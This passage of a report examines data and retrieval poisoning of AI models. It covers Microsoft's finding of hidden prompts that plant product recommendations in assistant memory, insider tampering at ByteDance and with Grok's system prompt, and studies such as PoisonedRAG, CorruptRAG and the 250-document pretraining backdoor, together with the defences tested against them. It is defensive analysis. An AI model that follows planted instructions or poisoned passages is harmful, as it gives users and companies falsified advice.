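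For a rough comparison, IBM's annual breach study, reported in *More Than One in Five Malicious UK Breaches are AI Generated* (2026), covered 602 organisations worldwide that had suffered a breach between March 2025 and February 2026. About one in five reported an attack on AI models or applications, and 92% of those lacked proper controls on access to their AI. These attacks include prompt injection and attempts to reconstruct training data, as well as poisoning. It would be surprising if poisoning alone had affected a larger share of companies in general than all attacks on AI had affected among companies known to have been breached. The two studies differ in countries and dates, but those differences probably don't account for the gap.

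IO's number nevertheless spread without these qualifications. TechInformed reported that one in four organisations "fell victim", and quoted IO's product chief, Sam Peters, who suggested that the attackers might want chaos for its own sake or might be preparing to demand money later. The article named no company where either had happened. The 26% is best read as the share of managers who ticked a box labelled data poisoning, not as a usable estimate of how often intruders poison models.

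### Why a lack of reports proves little

Before the public hears of a poisoning case, someone has to notice that the answers are wrong, trace the error to a deliberate change and publish the finding. Each step can fail. An employee who notices an error may correct that one answer and leave the altered document in place. Meyers compares this to a homeowner who finds damp in several rooms and assumes there are many leaks, when one pipe is causing all the damp. Even a company that finds the cause may not have to disclose it, since breach notification laws mostly concern personal data.

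Suppose, for illustration, that companies notice one poisoning in ten, trace three in ten of those to a deliberate change, and publish three in ten of the cases they trace. The chance that any one case becomes public is then q = 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.009, or just under 1%. If N cases occur independently, the chance that none becomes public is (1 − q)^N, which is about 40% for 100 cases. Seeing no public reports would therefore be only about two and a half times as likely if there were no poisonings as if there were 100.

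The lack of public reports would be much stronger evidence that cases are rare if the attack were easier to discover. If one case in ten became public, the chance of hearing about none of 100 would be roughly 1 in 38,000. The lack of reports is also evidence against very widespread poisoning. With 1,000 cases and the original value of q, the chance of no reports falls to about 1 in 8,000. On these assumptions, the public record is compatible with dozens of undiscovered cases but hard to reconcile with thousands.

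The real value of q is unknown, and it depends on the type of attack. Poisoning that ruined all of a model's answers would soon attract attention, so the lack of reports is stronger evidence against that kind of attack than against one that made the model slightly favour one supplier. Alsop (2026), in *A third of European organisations don't know if they've been hit*, reports a poll by the professional association ISACA in which 35% of European organisations could not say whether an AI-powered attack had hit them. The poll covered attacks that use AI, not attacks on a company's own model, so it is only an analogy, but it suggests that many companies could not reliably say whether something as subtle as poisoning had happened to them.

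### Planted recommendations without a break-in

There is better evidence that companies want to influence what AI assistants recommend. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that 31 companies had hidden prompts behind "Summarize with AI" buttons, a practice it calls AI Recommendation Poisoning. Its researchers had reviewed 60 days of links to AI assistants in email traffic. All 31 companies were real businesses, and one sold security products.

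The method uses two ordinary features of AI assistants. Many let a web link open a conversation with a message already filled in, and some save facts about the user for later conversations. Clicking the button fills in a request to summarize the page and an instruction to remember the company. If the assistant saves that instruction, it may treat it as the visitor's own preference when the visitor asks for buying advice weeks later.

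Some companies went further and tried to save whole passages of advertising, including lists of product features. Several of the prompts promoted health or financial services. Microsoft traced the trend to free tools that generate the buttons, so a website owner needs no technical skill to try the technique. The tools' makers advertise them as a way to get cited in future AI answers.

Microsoft found attempts but did not measure how many assistants saved the instructions or how many purchases changed as a result. It says that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour others had reported in its own assistant, Copilot. Its example of a finance chief who signs a contract worth millions on poisoned advice is hypothetical.

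Far fewer companies would break into a customer's systems to bias an assistant's advice than would add a button to a website. Adding a button costs almost nothing and may look to a marketing department like ordinary promotion, whereas a break-in is a crime that could lead to prosecution. But a successful intruder would gain more, because one altered passage in a shared retrieval store could affect every employee who asks about the subject, while a button affects only the assistant of the person who clicks it.

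A privately hosted assistant is open to the button trick only if it saves memories and accepts messages from links. Microsoft warns that instructions hidden in documents or emails can also alter an assistant's memory, so a supplier might alter the purchasing assistant's memory through a brochure that an employee asks it to summarise. Microsoft recommends looking for such attempts by searching email and chat records for suspicious links to assistants and by checking what the assistants have saved. Checking the saved memories might also reveal edits an intruder made directly, which the search for links would miss.

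## Insiders who altered a model: ByteDance and xAI

An intruder who steals an employee's login gets that employee's permissions. Cases in which staff changed a model therefore indicate what such an intruder could reach, although an insider also knows which files matter and which changes would look normal. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, dismissed an intern in 2024 for interfering with a model's training. In 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, twice said that someone had changed the system prompt of its chatbot, Grok, without approval.

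### The training project at ByteDance

ByteDance dismissed the intern in August 2024 but said nothing publicly until October, after rumours had spread on Chinese social media, according to Chen's *ByteDance terminates intern for sabotaging project, dismisses reports on losses*. The company confirmed that the intern had "maliciously interfered" with model training for a research project in its commercial technology team. In the statement, which Futurism quotes, it denied that this had affected commercial projects, online services or its large models. TechNode (2024) reported that the company also called claims that the incident had affected more than 8,000 graphics processors and cost millions of dollars exaggerated, but ByteDance gave no figure of its own.

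In an internal notice in November, ByteDance accused a former intern surnamed Tian of writing and altering code to attack the project's training runs in June and July 2024, according to 聯合新聞網's *實習生惡意攻擊且無悔意 字節跳動求償3600萬*, a report from Taiwan. According to the notice, he was unhappy with how the team allocated resources, and the attack wasted some of them. ByteDance did not explain in the notice what the code did.

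Accounts of the method come from other sources and are much less certain. 聯合新聞網 repeats a report that Tian put damaging code into a model that colleagues shared, which made their training results fluctuate unpredictably, and that engineers could not find the cause. 雷峰网's *当年「字节投毒实习生」田柯宇，估值 2 亿美元，要挑战李飞飞做世界模型*, an article from a Chinese technology site, claims that he hid code in a saved model file, and that this code ran when colleagues loaded the file, steered their training in the wrong direction and slowed it down. It also claims that more than 30 researchers lost a quarter's work. The article names no source for these details, and Yicai Global's *[Fact Check] TikTok Owner ByteDance Confirms Intern Sabotaged AI Model Training* had treated a similar story as an online rumour two years earlier.

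Tian Keyu, a postgraduate student at Peking University, has given different accounts of what he did. ByteDance insiders said that he at first denied the attack, blamed another intern and complained to the police about false rumours. In a 2026 interview, he said he had shut down another intern's program to free computing power for other researchers, which he admitted was wrong but described as a kind of vigilante act, according to 凤凰网's *字节跳动前实习生田柯宇获近3000万美元融资，创办世界模型公司叫板李飞飞* (2026). Shutting down a program is much cruder than hiding code in a model file, so his admission does not confirm the more elaborate story.

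ByteDance sued Tian in November 2024. It asked a Beijing court for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in compensation, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology, as Wang and Jin reported in *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m*. The court ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and to forfeit all his wages, according to a ruling that Bloomberg saw and 凤凰网 describes. 凤凰网 does not say when the court ruled or whether either side appealed. It also does not say which account of the method the court accepted, so the ruling is good evidence that Tian broke his contract but not that he hid code in a file.

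Chinese media often call the affair "poisoning", but in every version the interference involved code or running programs, not training data. That makes it closer to what Fendley and colleagues call model poisoning than to data poisoning. The reported effect was disruption, and nobody has claimed that a model learned to favour anyone.

The case still matters for a company worried about bias, because someone with permission to change training code could also use it to bias a model. If 雷峰网's account of the method is right, the team would have found nothing by checking the training examples and would have needed to check the shared model file instead.

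### An old login and 89 terabytes of deleted data

A criminal court has ruled on another insider case, at a technology company in Beijing. 星島頭條's *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026) relays the prosecutors' account. In the summer of 2024, the company moved a department that made short AI dramas to new servers and told its staff three times to move their files because they would lose access to the old servers. On 3 September, an engineer surnamed Wang logged in to the old servers with his username and password, which still worked. He couldn't find his own department's files. He then ran a command to force-delete a directory belonging to the AI games department, and went home.

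Maintenance staff noticed and stopped the deletion 17 hours later. By then the company had lost 89 terabytes, including years of training material and files for image and 3D models developed in-house. Wang said he had thought nobody needed the data. Prosecutors concluded that he wanted storage space to run an acquaintance's model on the company's machines. In March 2026 the court sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison and ordered him to pay 204,000 yuan. A higher court rejected his appeal.

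Wang did not try to change any model's answers. But an intruder with the same forgotten login could have done the same damage or deleted only a few chosen files. The company took most of a day to notice a deletion that stopped its model training altogether, so it could easily have missed a smaller one.

### Grok's instruction about Musk and Trump

Grok answers questions on the social network X, which Musk also owns. In February 2025, a user who posts as Wyatt Walls shared screenshots of its system prompt. VentureBeat reported that they showed an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". According to Latin Times, the line was in the part of the prompt that deals with search results. It therefore had much the same effect as removing those sources from a retrieval store.

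Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed the change. According to Fortune (2025), he said that an employee, believing it would help, had made the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". In another post he added that the employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet "fully absorbed xAI's culture". He also said that Musk had not been involved and that xAI removed the instruction as soon as users pointed it out. Futurism found that the prompt no longer contained the instruction.

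Nobody has published when the employee added the line, so exactly how long it was in place is unknown. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes the block as brief, and Grok 3, the affected version, had been out for only about a week. VentureBeat reports that Walls briefly got Grok to bypass the instruction and criticise both men.

### Grok's replies about South Africa

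The change in May was much easier to notice, because for several hours on 14 May 2025 Grok brought up the conspiracy theory of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) describes one such reply, to a baseball podcast that had asked for a player's statistics.

xAI published its explanation the next night. Gizmodo quotes the company as saying that "an unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt on X, made at about 3:15 that morning, had directed it to give a specific response on a political topic. This broke xAI's internal policies, the company said. The statement did not identify who had made the change, and Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that it did not mention what had happened to the staff involved.

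The precise time suggests that xAI had some record of the edit. Such a record would normally include the account used, but someone other than its owner could have made the edit with a stolen password. xAI has not published the record. Its own statements are the only source on who did what in both incidents, and the company had an obvious interest in attributing the changes to individuals acting alone.

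Finding the altered prompt did not show which answers it had affected. Grok also cast doubt on the number of Jews murdered in the Holocaust, and The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI had not clarified whether that reply came from the same change. xAI later said that it did. A company with a privately hosted model would have similar trouble identifying the affected answers after an intrusion.

### Why people noticed

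| | Access | Reported aim | Effect | Time to discovery | Strongest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, June–July 2024 | Intern in the team | More computing power for others, by his account | Disrupted training | Unknown, but before his dismissal in August | Civil ruling on breach of contract; the method is unconfirmed |
| Beijing company, September 2024 | Old login that still worked | Storage space, according to prosecutors | Deleted training data and model files | 17 hours | Criminal conviction, upheld on appeal |
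| xAI, February 2025 | Employee who could change the live prompt | To help, according to xAI | Grok told to ignore certain sources | Unknown, probably days at most | The prompt, which users could read, and xAI's confirmation |
| xAI, May 2025 | Unnamed person who got around review | Not stated | Political replies to unrelated questions | Hours | Public replies and xAI's statement |

Many of Grok's replies appear publicly on X, so in May users could see within hours that strangers were getting the same odd answers. Employees who use an internal assistant usually see only their own conversations. If the hypothetical purchasing assistant began to name one bearings supplier first, each buyer might think the suggestion was reasonable and have no reason to mention it.

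The May change to the prompt was easy to discover because it affected answers to questions that had nothing to do with South Africa. The February instruction applied to a narrower subject, and a user exposed it by posting the prompt itself. Babuschkin said xAI deliberately leaves its prompts open to users. A private company could similarly let its employees read the assistant's instructions, provided it keeps passwords and confidential material out of them.

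A prompt's text does not show whether the company approved it. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that in July 2025 xAI itself instructed Grok to assume that media viewpoints are biased, and that users complained of a shift to the right. That instruction and the one from February could look equally suspicious to a user. Distinguishing company policy from tampering would require a record of who requested and approved each change.

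### Review by a second person

Software companies commonly require a second person to compare new code with the old version and approve the changes before the system will release them. The same procedure works for a system prompt, which is usually short enough to read in full.

Babuschkin said the employee who changed Grok's prompt in February did so without anyone's agreement. In May, xAI said that someone had "circumvented" its existing review process for prompt changes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025). The company may have introduced the process between the two incidents, or the employee in February may have ignored it. xAI did not explain how the person in May got around it. The company promised additional checks so that employees could not change the prompt without review.

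The system that supplies the prompt to the model has to reject any text that a second person has not approved, because a rule that staff must ask a colleague will not stop an intruder. This matters most for a company that keeps its prompts in an ordinary database, as McKinsey did, where an edit can bypass the review.

If the system does enforce the rule, an intruder with one stolen login can propose a change but cannot approve it. He needs a second account or a change that looks harmless to the reviewer. For example, he could add a sentence telling the purchasing assistant to prefer suppliers that deliver within two days, when only one bearings supplier does. A busy colleague could easily approve that. The reviewer would be more likely to notice the effect if the system also showed how the assistant answered a fixed set of purchasing questions before and after the change.

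Review is harder to apply to work like the ByteDance intern's. Researchers may alter code and restart training many times a day, and few teams could have a colleague approve every run. It is more practical to separate permissions, so that an intern can change his own experiments but cannot stop other people's programs or overwrite the model files they load. The company can then require a second approval only for shared files and for any model it is about to deploy.

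xAI also began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could comment on every change, IT-Online reported. This helps only if the published text is the one Grok actually receives. Someone who edits the live prompt directly leaves the published copy untouched. An automatic comparison of the live prompt with the last approved version, repeated every few minutes, would catch such an edit, and a private company can run one without publishing anything.

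## Planted documents in a retrieval store

The hypothetical purchasing assistant's retrieval store holds 100,000 passages, and staff add new documents every day. Nobody can read the whole store before approving a change, though a colleague can do so for a system prompt. An intruder could slip in a few false passages. The danger depends on whether the retriever selects those passages when someone asks a question and whether the model then bases its answer on them.

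In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) planted false passages in retrieval stores of up to 21 million passages. They planted five for each target question, and in most tests the system gave their chosen wrong answer more than 90% of the time.

### How a planted passage reaches the answer

The retriever converts the question Q into an embedding with one encoder, f_Q, and each passage T_i with another, f_T, although the two can be the same. It then gives every passage a similarity score:

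S(Q, T_i) = Sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(T_i))

Sim is often the dot product, which multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds the results. Suppose embeddings had only three numbers and a question about bearings became (0.9, 0.1, 0.2). A passage on bearing prices at (0.8, 0.2, 0.1) would score 0.72 + 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.76, while one on paint at (0.1, 0.9, 0.3) would score 0.09 + 0.09 + 0.06 = 0.24. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers but are scored the same way. The k passages with the highest scores go to the model.

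The score reflects what a passage is about, not whether it is true, so a false price for bearings will score about as well as the correct one.

Zou and colleagues derive two conditions that a planted passage must meet. It must score among the top k passages for the question (the retrieval condition), and the model must give the attacker's answer when given only that passage (the generation condition). A passage can meet one condition and fail the other, so they build each passage from two parts. The first part closely matches the question, and the second, written by GPT-4, supports the false answer.

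Another experiment tested the two parts separately. On one dataset, the retriever selected the question-matching part every time, but the attack succeeded on only 3% of questions because the text contained no false answer. The false claim alone succeeded on 69%, although the retriever found only about half of those passages. On another dataset, the false claim alone succeeded every time. An attacker may therefore not need to know about embeddings. An ordinary-looking memo about bearings will tend to rank well for questions about bearings.

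### What the experiment found

The researchers used three public collections of passages: Natural Questions (2.7 million, from Wikipedia), HotpotQA (5.2 million, from Wikipedia) and MS-MARCO (8.8 million, from the web). For each collection, they picked 100 questions with short factual answers and had GPT-4 choose a wrong answer to each. They tested eight models, including GPT-4, Google's PaLM 2 and several small open models. The retriever passed five passages to the model. Without an attack, the system with PaLM 2 answered 70% to 83% of the questions correctly.

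In the main version of the attack, the attacker could not read the store or query the retriever or the model. Against GPT-4, the attack succeeded on 97% of questions from Natural Questions, 93% from HotpotQA and 92% from MS-MARCO. An attacker who also knew the retriever's internal parameters did only slightly better on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and no better on MS-MARCO. Adding more genuine passages barely reduced the success rate, which was still 95% on the Natural Questions set with a store of 21 million Wikipedia passages.

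These rates are slightly too high, because the researchers counted a success whenever the wrong answer appeared anywhere in the reply. One GPT-4 reply counted as a success even though it said that John Williams composed *The Phantom of the Opera* "in an alternate universe" and then named the real composer. When the researchers checked GPT-4's replies by hand, the attack's success rate fell from 97% to 92%.

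The number of planted passages that the model actually read mattered much more than the size of the store. Zou and colleagues varied that number while keeping the total at five, with these success rates:

| Planted passages among the five | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 54% | 44% |
| 2 | 76% | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | 84% | 78% | 84% |
| 4 | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

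Five planted passages would make up 0.005% of the purchasing assistant's store. If all five rank highest for "which supplier should we use for ball bearings?", they are the only documents the model receives for that question.

The attack also changed no answers across 1,000 questions that the attacker had not targeted. The retriever returned a planted passage for 0.3% of those questions.

*Architecture Matters* (2026), a comparison of RAG designs, argues that when planted documents fill the model's context, tests like this one show whether the model follows what it receives, not whether it can reason about conflicting evidence. This is a fair objection to the headline rates. A RAG system should rely on its documents, and a model that rejected five matching passages would be useless for looking up prices. The first row of the table is more informative, because there the model had four genuine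 passages and one false one, and still gave the wrong answer about half the time.

### A single passage against the truth

*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) limits the attacker to one passage per question. In its attack, CorruptRAG, the passage states the false answer and describes the correct one as out of date. This exploits models' tendency to favor whatever looks most recent.

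The CorruptRAG paper tested its attack on 100 questions from each of the same three collections, again with five retrieved passages, against four OpenAI models. With GPT-4o, CorruptRAG succeeded on 84% to 89% of questions, depending on the collection, compared with 52% to 67% for a single passage of the PoisonedRAG type. Across all four models, CorruptRAG's success rates ranged from 84% to 98%. Retrieving up to 30 passages instead of five made little difference.

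The attacker has to know the correct answer in order to dismiss it. He can get it by asking the assistant, or by reading the documents if he can open them.

This attack suits a company's documents because they often replace earlier ones. New price lists supersede old ones, and purchasing departments circulate notes cancelling last year's terms. An assistant instructed to ignore such updates would quote old prices. A company could instead have the system take dates and authors from the document system's own records rather than from the text, but this works only if the intruder cannot alter those records too.

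### When the intruder can edit or delete

Both experiments only added passages, as an attacker could do by editing Wikipedia or uploading a file. An intruder with full write access to the store can also change or remove existing passages.

Editing an existing passage makes both of Zou's conditions easier to meet. The passage that lists bearing suppliers already ranks highly for questions about bearings, so an intruder who changes one name or price in it needs to do little else to get it retrieved. The edit also removes the correct version, which would otherwise compete with the false one. The number of passages stays the same, and a search for new documents does not reveal the edit.

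Many stores keep a passage's text and its embedding in separate fields. If someone changes the text directly in the database and the system does not recompute the embedding, the retriever keeps ranking the passage by its old content. The company can look for such edits by recomputing the embeddings and checking which stored ones no longer match. But changing a price in the text may barely change its embedding, so comparing hashes of the text with those of a trusted copy is more reliable.

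*Trustworthy RAG* (2026) evaluates a tool for detecting poisoned passages, and one of its four test attacks makes only edits of this kind, swapping names and numbers inside existing documents. However, the attack poisons 30% of the documents, which would be 30,000 passages in the purchasing assistant's store. An intruder who wants to promote one bearings supplier might need to change only one or two passages, so a detector's results at 30% may be a poor guide to whether it would catch him.

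Deleting genuine passages weakens the evidence against a planted one. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini judge the five passages retrieved for each of 50 questions from Natural Questions, and for most questions it found fewer than three relevant. If a company's store is similar, an intruder could often remove every genuine answer to a question by deleting one or two passages. The retriever would replace them with the next best matches, but these would probably be about something else and so would not contradict even a single planted passage.

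An intruder who can do all this could probably beat the success rates for a single added passage, though neither experiment tested that. A company's store may also have more copies of important facts than Wikipedia does. The bearings price might appear in the contract, the price list and a dozen old orders, and the intruder would have to find them all.

### Shifting an opinion without stating a falsehood

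Unlike a question about a price, "Which supplier should we use?" often has no correct answer that someone can look up. An attacker can influence the reply just by changing which genuine opinions the model reads. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested a similar attack in *Black-Box Opinion Manipulation Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation of Large Language Models*. They argue that questions of opinion are a more serious target than questions of fact because fact-checking can correct a false fact more easily than a slanted summary.

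The researchers used about 30 passages per topic from the website ProCon.org, which argued for or against positions on public controversies. The retriever passed three passages to the model. The researchers added a short text to the start of passages that already supported the side they wanted, so that the retriever would rank them higher. They did not write any new arguments.

To find out what would raise a passage's ranking, the researchers first got the system to repeat the passages it had retrieved for various questions. They used these to train a small model to rank passages in a similar way, then tuned the added text against that model. This took more technical skill than the other attacks, but the attacker needed no access to the retriever itself.

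The researchers scored each answer 0 for opposing the position, 1 for being neutral and 2 for supporting it. In the table, a positive shift means answers moved towards the side the attacker wanted.

| Theme | Wanted side's share of the top three, before | After | Average shift, Llama 3 8B | Average shift, Qwen1.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government | 48% | 57% | 0.25 | −0.17 |
| Education | 28% | 39% | 0.50 | 0.42 |
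| Society | 39% | 56% | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Health | 33% | 44% | 0.50 | 0.67 |

A shift of 0.5 could mean that half the answers moved one step, from opposed to neutral or from neutral to supportive. This effect is much weaker than in the tests with false facts, but the attack also changed much less of the text given to the model, replacing fewer than one passage in five on average.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the models resisted on government topics because they were specially trained on such material. Chance is at least as likely an explanation. All eight averages in the table are close to multiples of one twelfth, which suggests that each was calculated from about a dozen answers, so one or two replies could account for the negative figure. Both models are also small and old. The experiment is good evidence that changing the ranking can change the slant of an answer, but not of how much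 it would change the answers of a model that companies use today.

For the purchasing assistant, the equivalent would be a store that contains both praise and complaints about a bearings supplier. If the retriever selects more of the praise, the assistant's summary will probably become more favourable. An investigator checking each passage for accuracy would find only genuine claims. An intruder with write access could get much the same result, without technical skill, by deleting some of the complaints.

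### Simple defences

One of the four inexpensive defences that Zou and colleagues tried was to have GPT-4 rephrase each question before the search, so that it matched the planted text less closely. When PaLM 2 answered the questions, this lowered the attack's success rate from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions, from 99% to 93% on HotpotQA and from 91% to 79% on MS-MARCO. The retriever still found most of the planted passages because they were about the right subject. For the same reason, an attacker does not have to guess an employee's exact wording.

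Removing duplicate passages had no effect, since GPT-4 had worded each planted passage differently. A filter based on perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model, could not remove the planted passages without also rejecting many clean ones. Retrieving more passages worked better. With 50 passages per question, five of them planted, the attack's success rate on HotpotQA fell to 41%, but the model has to read ten times as much text for every answer.

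The researchers also tested the attack on more elaborate systems. CRAG, one of these, checks whether retrieved passages are relevant before using them, much as McKinsey says Lilli does. The attack still succeeded on 74% to 78% of questions, because the planted passages were relevant. The success rate was lowest, at 52% to 72%, against an agent that could search several times before answering.

CorruptRAG got past most of the defences that Zhang and colleagues tried. Telling the model to ignore instructions inside retrieved text made almost no difference, because a CorruptRAG passage contains a false claim and no instruction. A language model that looked for suspicious passages caught 95% of planted instructions but only 10% of CorruptRAG passages. It also wrongly flagged 20% of clean text in the CorruptRAG test, so it was more likely to flag clean text than a poisoned passage.

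A strengthened version of the defense that retrieves more passages lowered CorruptRAG's success rate on Natural Questions from 97% to 80%. It lowered the success rate of a single PoisonedRAG passage much more, from 69% to 14% in the paper's table, although the accompanying text gives the lower figure as 1%.

### Reading each passage separately

In an ordinary RAG system, one false passage can affect how the model interprets all the others. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces RobustRAG, a method that prevents this by having the model answer from each passage separately and then combining the answers.

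Multiple-choice answers are easy to combine because the system can count votes. Suppose the retriever finds ten passages, and a passage planted by an intruder replaces the lowest-ranked one. Of the nine genuine passages left, four lead the model to supplier A, two to supplier B and three to no answer. The planted passage can add only one vote, so B can get at most three and A wins whatever the intruder wrote. In general, the result is safe if the winner's lead is larger than the number of planted passages.

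For free text, one version of RobustRAG collects keywords from the separate answers and discards those that appear in too few of them. The model writes its reply from the remaining keywords without seeing the passages again. Another version combines the model's predictions for each next word, and a planted passage can change each combined prediction only by a limited amount.

These limits make it possible to calculate the worst case. In tests using Mistral 7B, a small open model, and questions about recent news, the keyword version answered 71% correctly without an attack, compared with 69% for ordinary RAG. For 38% of questions, Xiang and colleagues could prove that the answer would be correct whatever a single planted passage contained, a guarantee that ordinary RAG does not offer.

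RobustRAG did better in tests than its guarantee. Against one PoisonedRAG passage among ten, it cut the attack's success from 80% to 15%, and 72% of answers were correct. The guaranteed accuracy is lower because it covers any possible passage, including one designed with full knowledge of the defence, while the test covered only the attack that the researchers tried.

The method ran 1.2 to 3.7 times slower than ordinary RAG. It also made longer answers worse. When Mistral wrote short biographies with no attack under way, its quality score fell from 78 out of 100 to 65 with the keyword version and to between 63 and 71 with the other version.

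### Where counting passages fails

RobustRAG depends on useful genuine passages outnumbering planted ones. When half of the ten passages were corrupt, the guarantee fell to zero. Xiang and colleagues consider a small number of corrupt passages realistic for web search, where an attacker would struggle to take over most of the top results. But an intruder who can write to a private store can plant six passages with little more effort than one.

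A private store may also contain too few genuine passages that answer a given question. If only the current price list gives the price of a certain bearing, the model will answer "I don't know" when given most of the other passages, and one planted passage with a false price is enough to tie with the real one.

Editing passages is harder to withstand than adding them, because one edit can take a vote from one answer and give it to another. If four of the ten original passages favour A, two favour B and four give no answer, an intruder who edits one A passage to favour B creates a three-to-three tie. The winning answer's lead therefore has to be more than twice the number of edited passages, whereas it only has to exceed the number of added ones.

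Some questions also need several documents at once. For example, a model has to read both an invoice and a contract to say whether they match, and it cannot do this if the system shows it only one document at a time. Xiang and colleagues suggest breaking such questions into simpler ones, but they did not test this.

*TrustRAG* (2025) tries to remove planted passages before the model answers. It sorts the retrieved passages into two groups by their embeddings and treats an unusually tight group as suspicious. *SeCon-RAG* (2025), which uses a similar filter, explains that passages planted for the same question often share phrasing or a template, so their embeddings lie close together.

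A single planted passage has no near-copies to form a group with. *TrustRAG* therefore also checks how much the wording of passages overlaps, which mainly keeps it from discarding clean passages grouped with one false one. It then compares the remaining passages with what the model learned in training.

That comparison can help with public facts. A model that learned in training who composed a carol may reject a passage that names someone else. The comparison helps little with a price the manufacturer negotiated last month, because that price was not in the model's training data. The clustering may also remove genuine company documents, since twelve monthly price lists or fifty contracts based on one template will look suspiciously alike. A company would have to check how many genuine documents the filter removes before relying on it.

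### Tests from 2026

Several papers from 2026 make the tests more realistic. *Architecture Matters* plants a single document and compares ordinary RAG with three more elaborate designs. It uses 921 questions from Natural Questions, all chosen because the clean store returns correct evidence among its top ten results, so the model always has a true answer available alongside the false one. The paper also treats the planted document as a stand-in for ordinary errors, such as outdated documents and conflicting versions of a policy.

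*Confundo* (2026) points out that working systems split documents into chunks before indexing them, and that earlier attacks work only on documents short enough to stay whole. Splitting can separate the part of a planted document that matches the question from the part that contains the false answer. The published success rates may therefore overstate what an attacker could achieve if he can only upload a file to a shared folder. They are a better guide to what an intruder with direct access to the index could do, since he can insert chunks that are already the right size.

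Newer attacks also target the defences. *Cordon-MAS* (2026) compares its own defence with RobustRAG and TrustRAG on five collections, including one of financial questions. The attacks it tests include sets of planted documents that support one another, which are a problem for any system that counts agreement as evidence. *PURPOSE* (2026) describes an attack on systems that try to resolve conflicts between sources, where the planted document has to look more reliable than the genuine ones. It reports more success against those systems than earlier attacks had, without the attacker knowing anything about how they work inside.

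These tests still rely mainly on public collections and often use models that companies have since replaced. *PRA-RAG* (2026), which proposes another way of combining passages with a provable guarantee, includes GPT-5-mini, but its standard test uses Mistral 7B. Stronger models may be better at detecting conflicts between passages or reporting them to the user. But when one passage lists a bearing at €4 and another lists it at €5, and both look like company documents, even a very capable model cannot determine the true price from the text alone. It can only report the conflict, and there will be no conflict if the intruder has edited the only genuine price.

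A company can get a more relevant figure by testing a copy of its own system. It could plant one false passage in the copied store for each of 50 questions that matter to the business, then count how often the assistant repeats the falsehood and how often it mentions a conflict. Repeating the test with edited and deleted passages would cover the other changes an intruder with write access could make. Fifty questions give only a rough estimate. If the attack succeeds on ten of them, the true rate could plausibly be from about 10% to 30%. That is still precise enough to distinguish a system that almost always repeats the falsehoods from one that rarely does.

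## How many poisoned training documents are needed

A poisoned training example competes with the whole training set, not just with the few passages retrieved for a question, as a planted passage does. Researchers had therefore usually assumed that an attacker must control a certain share of the training data, such as 0.1%. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that success depended on the number of poisoned documents, not their share. About 250 were enough to plant a simple backdoor in every model they trained from scratch.

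### Training a model to produce gibberish

The main experiments were on pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text from a huge collection. The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (another word for weights). They gave each model about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, a ratio that makes efficient use of computing power, so the smallest model learned from about 12 billion tokens and the largest from 260 billion.

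The backdoor was meant to make a model write gibberish whenever its input contained the trigger, the word "SUDO" in angle brackets. To make a poisoned document, the researchers took up to 1,000 characters from the start of an ordinary document, added the trigger, and followed it with 400 to 900 tokens picked at random. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 of these documents through the training data. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount of text. They ran every combination three times, which produced 72 models.

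To measure success, they had each model continue 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the results. For a text of n tokens, where p_i is the probability a language model gives to the i-th token, perplexity is

PPL = exp(−(1/n) × Σ ln p_i)

If a model gave every token a 1 in 200 chance, the perplexity would be 200. Sensible prose has low perplexity because each word is fairly predictable from the ones before it, while random tokens have very high perplexity. The researchers judged that an increase of more than 50 meant the text was noticeably damaged. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at all four model sizes, but the attack failed with 100 documents.

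### A constant number and a constant share

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The backdoor worked about equally well in both. If an attacker had needed to poison 0.1% of the data, they would have had to insert about 7,000 documents of the same length for the smallest model and 155,000 for the largest. A constant number makes large models easier targets, because their larger training sets offer more places to insert the same 250 documents.

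A larger model trains on more clean text, which could dilute the poison, but it also learns more from each example. Souly and colleagues suggest that these two effects may offset each other. Clean documents also probably do little to correct what the model learned from poisoned ones, because ordinary text almost never contains the trigger.

The researchers then tested a different behaviour on Pythia 6.9B, an open model whose developers published copies saved at many points in its training. They resumed training from the halfway point and taught the model to switch from English to German after a trigger of three Latin-sounding words. The poisoned share of the data ranged from 0.1% to 5%, but the success rate again followed the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. Putting many of them in the same batch, the group of examples a model processes before adjusting its weights, made each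 one less effective. The researchers think the model may need a certain number of separate adjustments to learn the behaviour.

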